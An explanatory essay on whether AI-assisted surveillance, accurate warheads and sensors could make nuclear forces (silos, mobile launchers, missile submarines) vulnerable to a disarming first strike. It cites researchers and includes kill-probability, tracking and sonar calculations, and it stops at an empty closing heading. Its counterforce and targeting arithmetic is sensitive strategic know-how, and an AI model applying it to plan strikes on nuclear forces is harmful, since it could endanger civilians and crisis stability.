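# Counterforce, ocean transparency and submarine survivability: can AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

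## What is a secure second strike, and why does deterrence depend on it?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive the attack. An opening nuclear attack is a first strike, and the reply to it is a second strike. A country has a secure second strike if it can absorb the heaviest first strike an opponent could mount and still inflict damage the opponent would find unacceptable.

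Six of the nine nuclear-armed states keep part of their force on nuclear-powered submarines that carry long-range ballistic missiles (SSBNs), because a submarine under the open ocean is very hard to find. Advances in AI, sensors and accurate weapons have raised doubts about whether submarines will stay hard to find, and whether missiles in silos, missiles on trucks and the networks that would carry an order to fire will remain secure. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that as long as deterrence holds, even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear state dictate to another, because the weaker state can still threaten nuclear escalation over whatever it cares about most. If AI breaks deterrence, that limit on the stronger state disappears. They listed three ways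 to break it: destroy the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the command networks, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives.

### Retaliation, counterforce and mutual assured destruction

The political scientist Daryl Press argues in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) that a splendid first strike is hard because of the physical character of nuclear weapons. They are small enough to hide, and so destructive that missing a few could be catastrophic for the attacker. Missile defences let some weapons through, so the attacker cannot count on shooting down the ones it missed. A deterrent also needs a government willing to use it, but that willingness matters only if some weapons survive.

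Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems, while countervalue attacks target cities and industry. A disarming first strike is the most extreme form of counterforce. It aims to destroy so much of the opponent's arsenal that the opponent either does not retaliate or inflicts only damage the attacker can tolerate.

Even in a second strike, the United States plans to aim at military targets rather than cities. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, point out that it currently prohibits the deliberate targeting of civilians. It therefore needs an arsenal that can survive an attack and then destroy hundreds of hardened military sites. (Lieber and Press think Washington should reconsider the prohibition, partly because it requires so many weapons.) A rival cannot easily tell whether such an arsenal is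 meant for a first strike or a second.

When both sides have a secure second strike, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD. MAD is a condition, not a policy, so two governments can be in it even if both plan counterforce attacks and dislike the situation, and announcing a different doctrine will not get them out. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, date MAD between the superpowers to the mid-1960s. By then each side had so many weapons on so many kinds of launcher, and guidance was so poor, that any disarming attack would have left the victim with plenty of weapons to fire back. They also argue that MAD no longer holds between every pair of nuclear rivals, because accuracy and sensors have improved and arsenals have shrunk. The point about shrinking arsenals no longer fits every case, since China, one of their examples,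 is now in the middle of a large build-up.

### How weapons survive, and where each state keeps them

Military planners have relied on what Lieber and Press, in a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, call hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening means putting a missile or command post inside reinforced concrete, so that only a very close hit will destroy it. Concealment means moving and hiding forces. Redundancy means having a large force of several kinds, so that no single method of attack can reach all of it.

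A silo is tough, but its location is known. A mobile launcher (a truck that carries and fires a missile) or a submarine is fragile once an attacker finds it, so it relies almost entirely on staying hidden. Bombers on a runway are neither tough nor hidden. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, a type that carries nuclear cruise missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellite images taken since then show most of the remaining Tu-95s at one base, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, and the smaller fleet of Tu-160 bombers spread among several.

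The nuclear states combine these methods very differently. The table uses January 2026 estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The American figure for boats at sea comes from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). For the United States and Russia, the launcher column covers only intercontinental missiles, and the aircraft column covers only heavy bombers.

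| State | Usable warheads | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Usually at sea | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324, silo and mobile | 13 | uncertain; about 2 in refit | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all silos | 14 | 8 to 10 | 65 |
| China | 620 | 775, silo and mobile | 6 | about 1 | 20 |
| France | 290 | none | 4 | at least 1 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | 1 | none |
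| India | 190 | 88 | 3 | 1, occasionally | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | none | none | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | none | none | about 50 |
| North Korea | about 60 | number uncertain | none operational | none | none known |

Israel also has five diesel-electric submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles. China's launcher total includes 300 for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Kristensen and Korda think only a third of those launchers have a nuclear role.

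Countries differ in how much they rely on submarines, silos and trucks. Of the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed, about 970 are on submarines. Russia has about 892 on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. Britain relies entirely on submarines. China assigns only 72 of its 620 warheads to submarines and relies much more on silos and trucks. The United States has no truck-mounted missiles because, Winter-Levy argues, Americans would not tolerate nuclear weapons being driven around near their cities.

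Only some of a country's missile submarines are on patrol at any time. Of the eight to ten American boats normally at sea, Kristensen and colleagues think four or five are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days. Britain always keeps one boat at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. There is little public information about Russian patrols. Kristensen's *Russian Strategic Submarine Patrols Rebound* reports that US naval intelligence counted ten patrols by Russian missile submarines in 2008, three in 2007 and none in 2002. That was too few to keep a boat constantly at sea, but Russia has since received eight new submarines, so these counts are a poor guide to its current patrols.

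Day-to-day readiness matters on land too. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its launchers. China mostly does the same, keeping perhaps 34 warheads with operational forces at any time. Such an arsenal might survive well if attacked after a week of rising tension but badly in a surprise attack.

### The arithmetic of near-perfection

Suppose an attacker faces ten missile submarines at sea and can destroy each with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is *p*¹⁰. With *p* at 0.95, which would be very hard to achieve against even one submarine, that chance is only about 60%. At 0.99 it is about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker needs a *p* of about 0.999.

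Larger forces are more demanding still. China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, so the same sum looks like this:

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 1 | All of 10 | All of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% | effectively zero |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

If an attacker must destroy both the ten submarines and the 132 launchers, a 0.99 probability of success per target gives about a 24% chance of destroying all 142. The probability for each target, *p*, is itself the product of the chances of finding the target, tracking it until the weapon arrives, and having the weapon work. If each of those steps has a 98% chance of success, *p* is about 94%.

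A single surviving submarine matters because it can carry enough warheads to destroy any country's major cities. Winter-Levy puts the maximum at 200, but even the normal load of an American submarine, about 80 to 100, would be enough. That range combines Kristensen and Korda's estimate of four or five warheads per missile with the 20 missiles per submarine given in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

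As the first column of the table shows, an attacker's chance of success against a country with one submarine at sea is *p*. A country with more targets is safer because the attacker must destroy all of them, and the probabilities multiply.

The whole calculation depends on its weakest assumption, which is that submarine losses are independent. Independence means that losing one submarine tells you nothing about the fate of the next. That is a fair assumption if boats are lost through bad luck, such as a chance encounter or a careless manoeuvre. But a new way of detecting submarines, a noisy pump fitted to every boat in the class, or a stolen code that gives away all the patrol areas would expose the whole fleet at once.

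If each of ten submarines has a 95% chance of being destroyed, and each loss is independent of the others, the chance of losing all ten is about 60%. In the extreme case, the fate of all ten depends on whether one detection method works. The chance of losing them all then rises to 95%, even though the odds for any single boat haven't changed. Ten submarines of one design therefore offer much less protection than the first calculation suggests, which is the best argument for keeping several kinds of force.

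Shared risk also endangers the attacker. An attack that falls short usually leaves one submarine in the independent case, but in the extreme case it leaves all ten, and the attacker faces the full retaliatory force. Since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, an attacker relying on a new method would struggle to know whether the true odds of failure were 5% or 50%.

### How much survivability is enough?

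Specialists have disagreed for decades about questions such as whether a leader would attack with a 90% chance of complete success. Press sorts them into optimists and pessimists.

The optimists include McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and the political scientists Kenneth Waltz, Richard Ned Lebow and Avery Goldstein. They think a vulnerable arsenal still deters very well. Goldstein argues that a nuclear state does not have to convince an aggressor that retaliation is certain or even likely, because the possibility is enough. Almost nothing a government might want is worth a 10% chance of losing several cities. By this standard, the ten submarines above deter comfortably even if each has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed.

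The pessimists reply that this describes a calm leader in peacetime, whereas deterrence also has to hold against one who is desperate, enraged or convinced that war is unavoidable. A leader who expects war weighs a 10% risk against being attacked anyway by an undamaged enemy, rather than against peace. Pessimists therefore think retaliation should be "assured". They also want it to threaten far more damage than optimists do, who think the threat to a couple of cities is plenty.

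Press observes that governments have sided almost unanimously with the pessimists about their own forces. China was the long-standing exception. It accepted a small and vulnerable arsenal for years, but is now building an assured one. This record is good evidence of what governments are willing to rely on, but weaker evidence that the optimists are wrong, since China was not attacked with nuclear weapons in those decades.

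The disagreement arises partly because optimists focus on the attacker and pessimists on the defender. A little doubt about whether a first strike would succeed is enough to deter an attacker, but a defender needs to be highly certain that its forces would survive before it feels safe. A prudent government could therefore feel unsafe in many situations where no sane government would attack it.

### Crisis stability and launch on warning

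Both camps mostly agree that making nuclear forces more vulnerable is dangerous. Press gives two reasons. Vulnerability may tempt an opponent to try a disarming strike during a crisis or a war. Fear of such a strike also leads a state to build more weapons, put them on higher alert and trust its opponent less, even if the opponent never intended to attack. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or fears that the other will.

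Some weapons weaken deterrence more than others. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos, according to Kristensen and Korda. If those silos also hold multi-warhead missiles, they are both the most valuable targets and the easiest to lose, so their owner has a reason to fire early.

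A country with vulnerable silos can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The warheads would then hit empty silos. However, leaders would have only minutes to decide based on sensor data, and they could not recall the missiles if the warning was false.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia's missiles, in silos and on submarines, can launch within minutes. The deterrence policy Russia published in 2024 allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. China seems to be moving in the same direction. The US Department of Defense says that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental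 missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and that ground radars can probably confirm the alert. China reaffirmed in November 2025 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, but a launch on a false alarm would unintentionally break that promise.

A government that trusts its submarines to survive has less need to run this risk, because it can wait to see whether warheads land and still retaliate.

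## Have accurate weapons and better surveillance made land-based nuclear forces easier to destroy?

Launch on warning appeals most to governments that doubt their missiles would survive an attack. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that those doubts are increasingly justified, because accurate warheads make hardening less effective and better sensors make concealment harder. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

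The argument goes back to 2006, when Lieber and Press modelled an American first strike on Russia. They chose Russia as the hardest case because it had the largest arsenal after America's. Cold War analysts had used the same models to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. With modern accuracy and a smaller Russian force, the models suggested that the United States could disarm Russia. Russian missile submarines were then patrolling so rarely that there was probably none at sea for long stretches, which made such a strike easier. The technology behind accurate weapons is widely available, and Lieber and Press think Russia, China and Pakistan can all use it. They have since said that the balance between Washington and Moscow was never their main point.

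### Accuracy and missile silos

The textbook estimate of the chance that a single warhead destroys a hardened silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)²)

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within the lethal radius, and half of all warheads land within the median miss distance. If the two distances are equal, the kill probability is 50%. Halving the median miss distance raises it to 94%.

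| Lethal radius ÷ median miss distance | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

A bigger warhead helps much less than a more accurate one. Lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful. The formula leaves out warheads that fail to arrive or explode. If one in ten fails, the 94% falls to about 85%.

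In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If we ignore weapon failures, those figures correspond to ratios of roughly 0.37 and 1.8 in the formula, a fivefold improvement. They credit better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation.

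*Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* describes another cause, a fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion to make up for errors in the warhead's path. Kristensen and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that all American submarine warheads could destroy hard targets, up from about 20% a decade earlier. Submarines once mainly threatened cities and other soft targets. By these estimates, they have added hundreds of warheads to the force that can attack silos.

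Lieber and Press say an attacker could plausibly eliminate even 200 hardened silos. If each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its silo and failures were independent, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos standing on average. Two per silo would leave about two on average, with only about a 13% chance of destroying all 200. That would take 400 warheads, roughly as many as the four or five American submarines on hard alert carry. Three per silo would raise the chance of destroying every silo to about 82%.

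When several warheads were sent at one silo, the first explosion could destroy or deflect the warheads behind it, a problem called fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why Lieber and Press think better accuracy has removed this problem. In 1985, roughly a quarter of the warheads on American intercontinental missiles, and virtually all of those on submarines, would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it, while still endangering the next warhead. Lieber and Press argue that a warhead today either hits or fails in flight, and one that fails in flight doesn't explode and disrupt the next one.

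That reasoning assumes that warheads fail independently. A fault in a shared fuze design, or jamming that sends every missile off course in the same way, would probably make both warheads fail.

Critics have mostly accepted the technical claim about silos. A 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society called it credible but questioned its strategic importance and doubted that any critical shift had occurred. That doubt is reasonable because the 90% figure applies to a silo with its missile still inside, and long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, which leaves time to launch on warning. A country with submarines at sea could also retaliate without its silos.

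Glickman argues in *Missile Defense of the ICBM Leg* that more accurate Russian and Chinese missiles are making American silos more vulnerable as well. He proposes putting missile defences around the silo fields, which he considers cheaper and less controversial than moving the missiles onto trucks.

### Smaller warheads and conventional bombs

Accuracy also lets an attacker use less powerful weapons. An explosion close to the ground draws up soil and debris that come down as radioactive fallout. A small warhead that arrives very close to its target can explode high enough to avoid most fallout and still destroy a silo. Cold War planners expected any large counterforce attack to kill millions of civilians through fallout. Lieber and Press argue that the right combination of accuracy and low yield would produce almost no fallout and therefore cause far fewer deaths. Ludvik thinks this makes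 striking first much more attractive, especially in a crisis.

The low-casualty claim covers only hardened targets whose positions the attacker knows exactly. It excludes deaths from retaliation if any weapons survive. An attacker who has to strike a whole region to destroy a mobile launcher somewhere in it can't use the same method.

Lieber and Press argue that even accurate conventional bombs are not good enough. They put the most powerful American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, at the equivalent of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, and the smallest American nuclear weapon at about 300 tons. The nuclear weapon is therefore 60 to 100 times as powerful, which gives it a lethal radius about four times as large under the cube-root rule. In the formula for silos, quadrupling the lethal radius raises a 16% chance of destroying the target to 94%. A conventional weapon needs a direct hit on a hardened target,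 and jamming, air defences or bad weather can easily prevent one.

Ludvik takes the conventional threat more seriously. He finds that in past crises, governments considering an attack on another state's nuclear arsenal strongly preferred to use conventional weapons. A leader who would never order a nuclear first strike might order a conventional one, even if it were less likely to succeed. None of the crises he studied between a small nuclear power and a much stronger rival ended in a disarming strike, though the small arsenals were often vulnerable.

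### Finding a truck from orbit

An attacker's main problem with mobile launchers is finding them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made this much easier.

Ordinary camera satellites are a limited threat. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that one commercial group of 21 satellites passes over a given target about six times a day, and its owner plans to raise that to 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land only about 30% of the time. Using a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that a satellite camera could have seen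 all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the satellite's own movement to imitate a much larger antenna and build a detailed image. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine at North Korea’s Sinpo* (2020) describes how a commercial radar image revealed an experimental missile submarine that North Korea had hidden from cameras under an awning at a dock. A different radar mode detects moving vehicles but loses them when they stop.

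Continuous coverage is the hard part, because a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view and it takes many of them to watch one place all the time. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a 21-satellite military system that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20–40% of the time, and raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites. On the most optimistic assumptions, its motion-detecting mode would have covered the area 40–67% of the time when looking for fairly fast vehicles.

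Those costs have since fallen sharply. The Finnish company ICEYE has built small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can survey about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could. At that rate, about 2,100 of them would match the 21 large satellites and cost $10–21 billion, well under the old price. The comparison is crude, because small antennas are worse at detecting slow vehicles. But a constellation of that size is no longer far-fetched, so it is risky to rely on the 2007 prices to keep mobile missiles safe.

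Country size matters too. Lieber and Press's most detailed case is North Korea, where they mapped the road network and modelled how much of it an attacker's sensors could watch. The launchers looked very exposed. But as Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that the radar system then under discussion in Washington could follow Chinese launchers persistently, but he did not think their survival was guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal.

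### Recognising launchers with AI

Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said machine learning is well suited to this work. States parade their launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train on, and the launchers' size, weight and speed are often known. He thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search, and then bomb, by orders of magnitude. Fetter and Sankaran cite a US military research programme, reported in 2018, that trained algorithms to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a missile.

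Launchers are hard to pick out because they are very rare among the vehicles on a country's roads. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an algorithm that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01% of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies roughly a million other vehicles for each launcher. An attacker could rule out some of these false targets by checking each candidate again from another angle or with another sensor, but the launchers may move in the meantime.

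Some of the evidence that AI is unreliable at recognising targets is old. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force target-recognition program that did well under perfect conditions, but when the angle of view changed, it was right only about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. That test became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved a lot since. Many of the experiments in which researchers fooled neural networks with tiny changes to an image are also old, although attackers kept finding ways around the defences that other researchers proposed.

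Better image recognition does not help when a missile carrier looks like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose carrier looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of similar lorries were on Soviet roads. No algorithm could have identified the missile carriers from satellite pictures alone. It would have needed other clues, such as radio traffic, escort vehicles or a record of where each lorry had been. The defender can fake some of these clues. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce convincing false radio traffic, and that a defender could afford hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

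Peacetime tests would not settle whether such a system works, because the defender need not reveal all its countermeasures before a war. Fetter and Sankaran compare this to the Patriot missile defence system in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi missiles broke up as they descended, which confused the system, and engineers made eleven software changes before it could handle the problem. They could learn from one attack to the next, which would not be possible in a single disarming strike.

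### MacDonald's model of hiding and seeking

In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, Thomas MacDonald simulated how often different constellations of radar satellites would detect mobile missile launchers and how the searcher's uncertainty would grow between detections. He then calculated how many weapons an attack would need. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Because the satellites were vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, he concluded that they were unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile missiles.

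In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other scholars have underestimated how hard tracking is because they implicitly assume that the defender operates its launchers badly. In his view, simple changes in how crews move and hide the launchers would make them survivable today. His cost estimate looks less secure than this point about countermeasures, since small satellites may turn out much cheaper.

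The simplest of these changes is to time the launchers' movements. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can drive while none is overhead and hide before the next one arrives. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) criticises Lieber and Press for playing down gaps of tens of minutes between satellite passes, each long enough for a launcher to travel tens of kilometres.

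If a truck averages 40 kilometres an hour and the gap lasts half an hour, it can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where satellites last detected it. If it must stay on one road, the searcher has 40 kilometres of road to check. If it can go in any direction, the search area is about 1,250 square kilometres. After a second unseen move of the same length, the road distance doubles to 80 kilometres, but the area quadruples to about 5,000 square kilometres. The uncertainty keeps growing unless the searcher spots the truck in the open again or rules out some of the routes.

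Launchers can also hide in tunnels or under bridges. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described MacDonald's suggestion of putting netting over roads so that an attacker can't tell which covered stretch contains a vehicle. The material matters, as the North Korean awning shows, because cloth that blocks a camera may be nearly transparent to radar, while a fine metal mesh can block radar too. Decoys also help, because an attacker fooled by one would use as many weapons on it as on a real launcher.

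In a crisis, the defender could jam the radar satellites or shoot some down, then move its launchers during the gap in coverage. This would be provocative and might look like preparation for a nuclear attack. It also works better against 21 large satellites than against 2,000 small ones, which an opponent could replace quickly. Cheap constellations probably weaken attacks on satellites more than any other countermeasure here, since netting and decoys still work however many satellites there are.

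The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in hunting mobile missiles. Much of that work is secret, so public models may miss capabilities on either side of the hunt.

### From finding a launcher to destroying it

Even if an attacker knew where every launcher was when it fired, its missiles would take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher that received warning could drive away in that time. The attacker could spread warheads over everywhere the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take from several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for each one that can use other roads or drive off-road.

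Attacking China's 132 or so mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles with a dozen warheads each would take almost 1,600 warheads, about nine-tenths of those the United States has deployed. Using three dozen on each would take more than 4,700, which exceeds the entire usable American arsenal.

If AI cut the area that might contain a launcher by a factor of ten, the number of warheads needed to destroy it would fall by roughly the same factor. AI can remove uncertainty about where the launcher was when the attacker fired, but the launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. The attacker can remove that added uncertainty only by continuing to watch the launcher and steering the weapon towards it.

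The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new information after launch, partly for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an attacker would need either a very large force or new long-range missiles. Armed drones already circling near the launchers would cut the delay between finding a launcher and striking it to almost nothing, but they would have to survive deep inside Russian or Chinese air defences.

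Mobile launchers are much more vulnerable before they leave their bases, because a truck in a known garage is a fixed target with little protection. Fetter and Sankaran worry that an attacker whose satellites can spot the first signs of dispersal could be tempted to strike before the trucks scatter. Mobile missiles might therefore be quite exposed at the start of a crisis, even if they are very safe a day into it.

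### Which countries does the argument cover?

In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder, Benoît Pelopidas and colleagues argued that the pair's 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. They therefore doubted that a new era of counterforce had begun for the United States.

Lieber and Press replied in the same exchange, and they already concede part of the point in their 2017 Belfer Center summary, where they expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. They also insist that no delivery system is inherently secure, citing periods of the Cold War when the United States followed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Those periods show that submarines can become vulnerable, but they are poor evidence that American ones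 are vulnerable now. The objection succeeds against a claim about every nuclear state, but it is much weaker for North Korea, which has no operational missile submarines and few roads on which to hide missile trucks.

### Evidence from recent wars

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 is the clearest recent case of conventional weapons destroying nuclear-capable forces. Ukraine had smuggled the drones deep into Russia. The bombers were large, unprotected and parked at known airfields, so finding them didn't require AI. The attack showed that a country without nuclear weapons could get cheap drones close enough to hit the bombers, and that Russia would not necessarily respond with a nuclear weapon.

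The attack would have failed as a disarming strike because it left Russia with most of its heavy bombers and all of its land-based missiles and submarines. It gives little evidence about whether launchers hidden in forests can be destroyed, but it suggests that launchers parked in their garrisons and submarines in port could be vulnerable.

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, tested AI at a much larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. A disarming strike needs that kind of speed because the attacker must hit many targets before the victim can react.

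One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

If those reports are right, the attackers knew exactly where the building was but were wrong about what was in it. Information about a building can stay accurate for years, but in this case it had gone out of date and nobody corrected it in time. Information about a mobile launcher can go out of date in half an hour. The count of 1,000 targets also doesn't show how many others the United States failed to find. Missing some targets may not matter much in a campaign against a country without nuclear weapons, but an attacker trying to disarm China or Russia would need to know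 how many it had missed, and that number would need to be close to zero.

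## What does it take to find and follow a submerged submarine?

A submerged missile submarine can stay hidden from satellites for weeks, in an area that may cover millions of square kilometres, whereas a missile truck can be photographed whenever it is in the open. Strategic anti-submarine warfare means finding these submarines, following them and being ready to destroy them. It is much harder than protecting ships from submarines, because a convoy's escorts only have to keep submarines away, while a navy planning a disarming strike has to know where every missile submarine is.

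In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years. One of his main reasons is that the attacker must complete several stages, and the defender can add uncertainty at each one.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Bring a sensor within range of the submarine | The area is too big, and the submarine keeps moving |
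| Detection | Pick the submarine's signal out of the noise | The signal is too faint, or false alarms swamp it |
| Identification | Establish that the contact is a missile submarine | Ships, other submarines and decoys look similar |
| Localisation | Fix its position well enough to aim a weapon | The sensor gives a direction but no distance |
| Continuous tracking | Keep that position up to date | Contact breaks, or false tracks multiply |
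| Simultaneous attack | Destroy every boat before any can fire | One track is lost or one order arrives late |

### Why sound works where radar and light fail

Seawater conducts electricity, so it quickly absorbs most radio waves, including radar. Very-low-frequency radio penetrates about 10 metres, and higher frequencies only millimetres. A US naval textbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists puts the reach of light in seawater at tens of metres. *Climate Change and Military Power* (Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues, 2024) gives about 100 metres as the upper limit for all electromagnetic waves. Sound can travel much farther, for tens or hundreds of kilometres and sometimes thousands.

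Low-frequency sound travels furthest underwater. By the textbook's formula, seawater absorbs only about a quarter of a decibel from a 500-hertz sound over 100 kilometres, but about 100 decibels from a 10,000-hertz sound. Each loss of 10 decibels cuts the sound's power to a tenth, so a loss of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it. *Sonar Equation Example*, a page about passive sonar on the underwater-sound education website DOSITS, describes a project that sent low-frequency sound from a seamount off California to receivers near Hawaii, 3,000 kilometres away.

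Sound rarely travels through the sea in a straight line. It bends towards water in which it moves more slowly, and its speed depends mostly on temperature and depth. Where the surface is warm and the water below is cooler, sound bends downwards and leaves a shadow zone that little of it reaches. A drop of 2°C over the top 10 metres is enough to start a shadow zone about a kilometre away. Below about 1,000 metres the temperature is nearly constant and the rising pressure speeds sound up, so it bends back towards the surface. It can arrive there in a ring about 50 kilometres from the source, called a convergence zone, and again about 50 kilometres further out. A ship might therefore hear a submarine 50 kilometres away but miss it at 30. Submarine commanders use shadow zones to hide.

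### Listening and pinging

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones called hydrophones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull. The submarine's crew cannot tell that anyone is listening. In the 1950s the United States began laying hydrophones on the seabed to detect Soviet submarines.

Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It can detect a silent submarine, and Gilli and colleagues think it now generally works at longer range than passive sonar because modern submarines are so quiet. But the pulse also reveals the searcher. In DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example* for active sonar, a typical submarine-search sonar sends a 220-decibel pulse at 8,000 hertz. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions, about 133 decibels reach a submarine 10 kilometres away. With a typical reflection from the hull, only about 62 decibels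 return to the searcher. The submarine receives a signal more than ten million times as powerful as the echo, so it can usually hear the searcher well beyond the range at which the searcher could detect it.

### The sonar equation

A passive sonar can detect a submarine if:

source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain ≥ detection threshold

The example in this table comes from the naval textbook, with the figures rounded. The submarine is 10 kilometres away.

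| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | Sound the submarine gives off, measured one metre away | 100 dB |
| Transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on the way | 40 dB |
| Background noise | Noise from waves, shipping, sea life and the searcher's own vessel | 63 dB |
| Array gain | How much of that noise the receiver removes by listening in one direction | 8 dB |
| Detection threshold | How far the signal must exceed the remaining noise | 3 dB |

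The submarine's sound arrives at 60 decibels, which is fainter than the background. The array gain reduces the background to 55 decibels, so the signal is 5 decibels above it, 2 more than the sonar needs to detect the submarine. Both the signal and the noise fluctuate, so "detect" here means a 50% chance of noticing the submarine.

A longer line of hydrophones raises the array gain because it can listen in a narrower beam. Listening for longer also helps to separate a steady signal from random noise. Both methods have limits, since a vessel can tow only so much cable and the submarine moves while the sonar is listening. Better software, including AI, mostly helps with this part of the equation and can't change how much noise the submarine or the sea makes.

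Transmission loss is the most uncertain term. The textbook gets 40 decibels by assuming that the surface and seabed confine the sound, so that it spreads outwards like a widening cylinder. On that assumption, this sonar could detect the submarine about 16 kilometres away. If the sound spread in all directions like a growing sphere, the range would be about 130 metres. Sound usually spreads like a sphere until it fills the depth of the water, about 370 metres in this example, so the textbook's answer is very optimistic. A modern sonar with a long array can tolerate far more loss. Gilli and colleagues assume 80 decibels for a good one, which gives a range of about 10 kilometres even with spherical spreading.

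### Quieter boats and noisier seas

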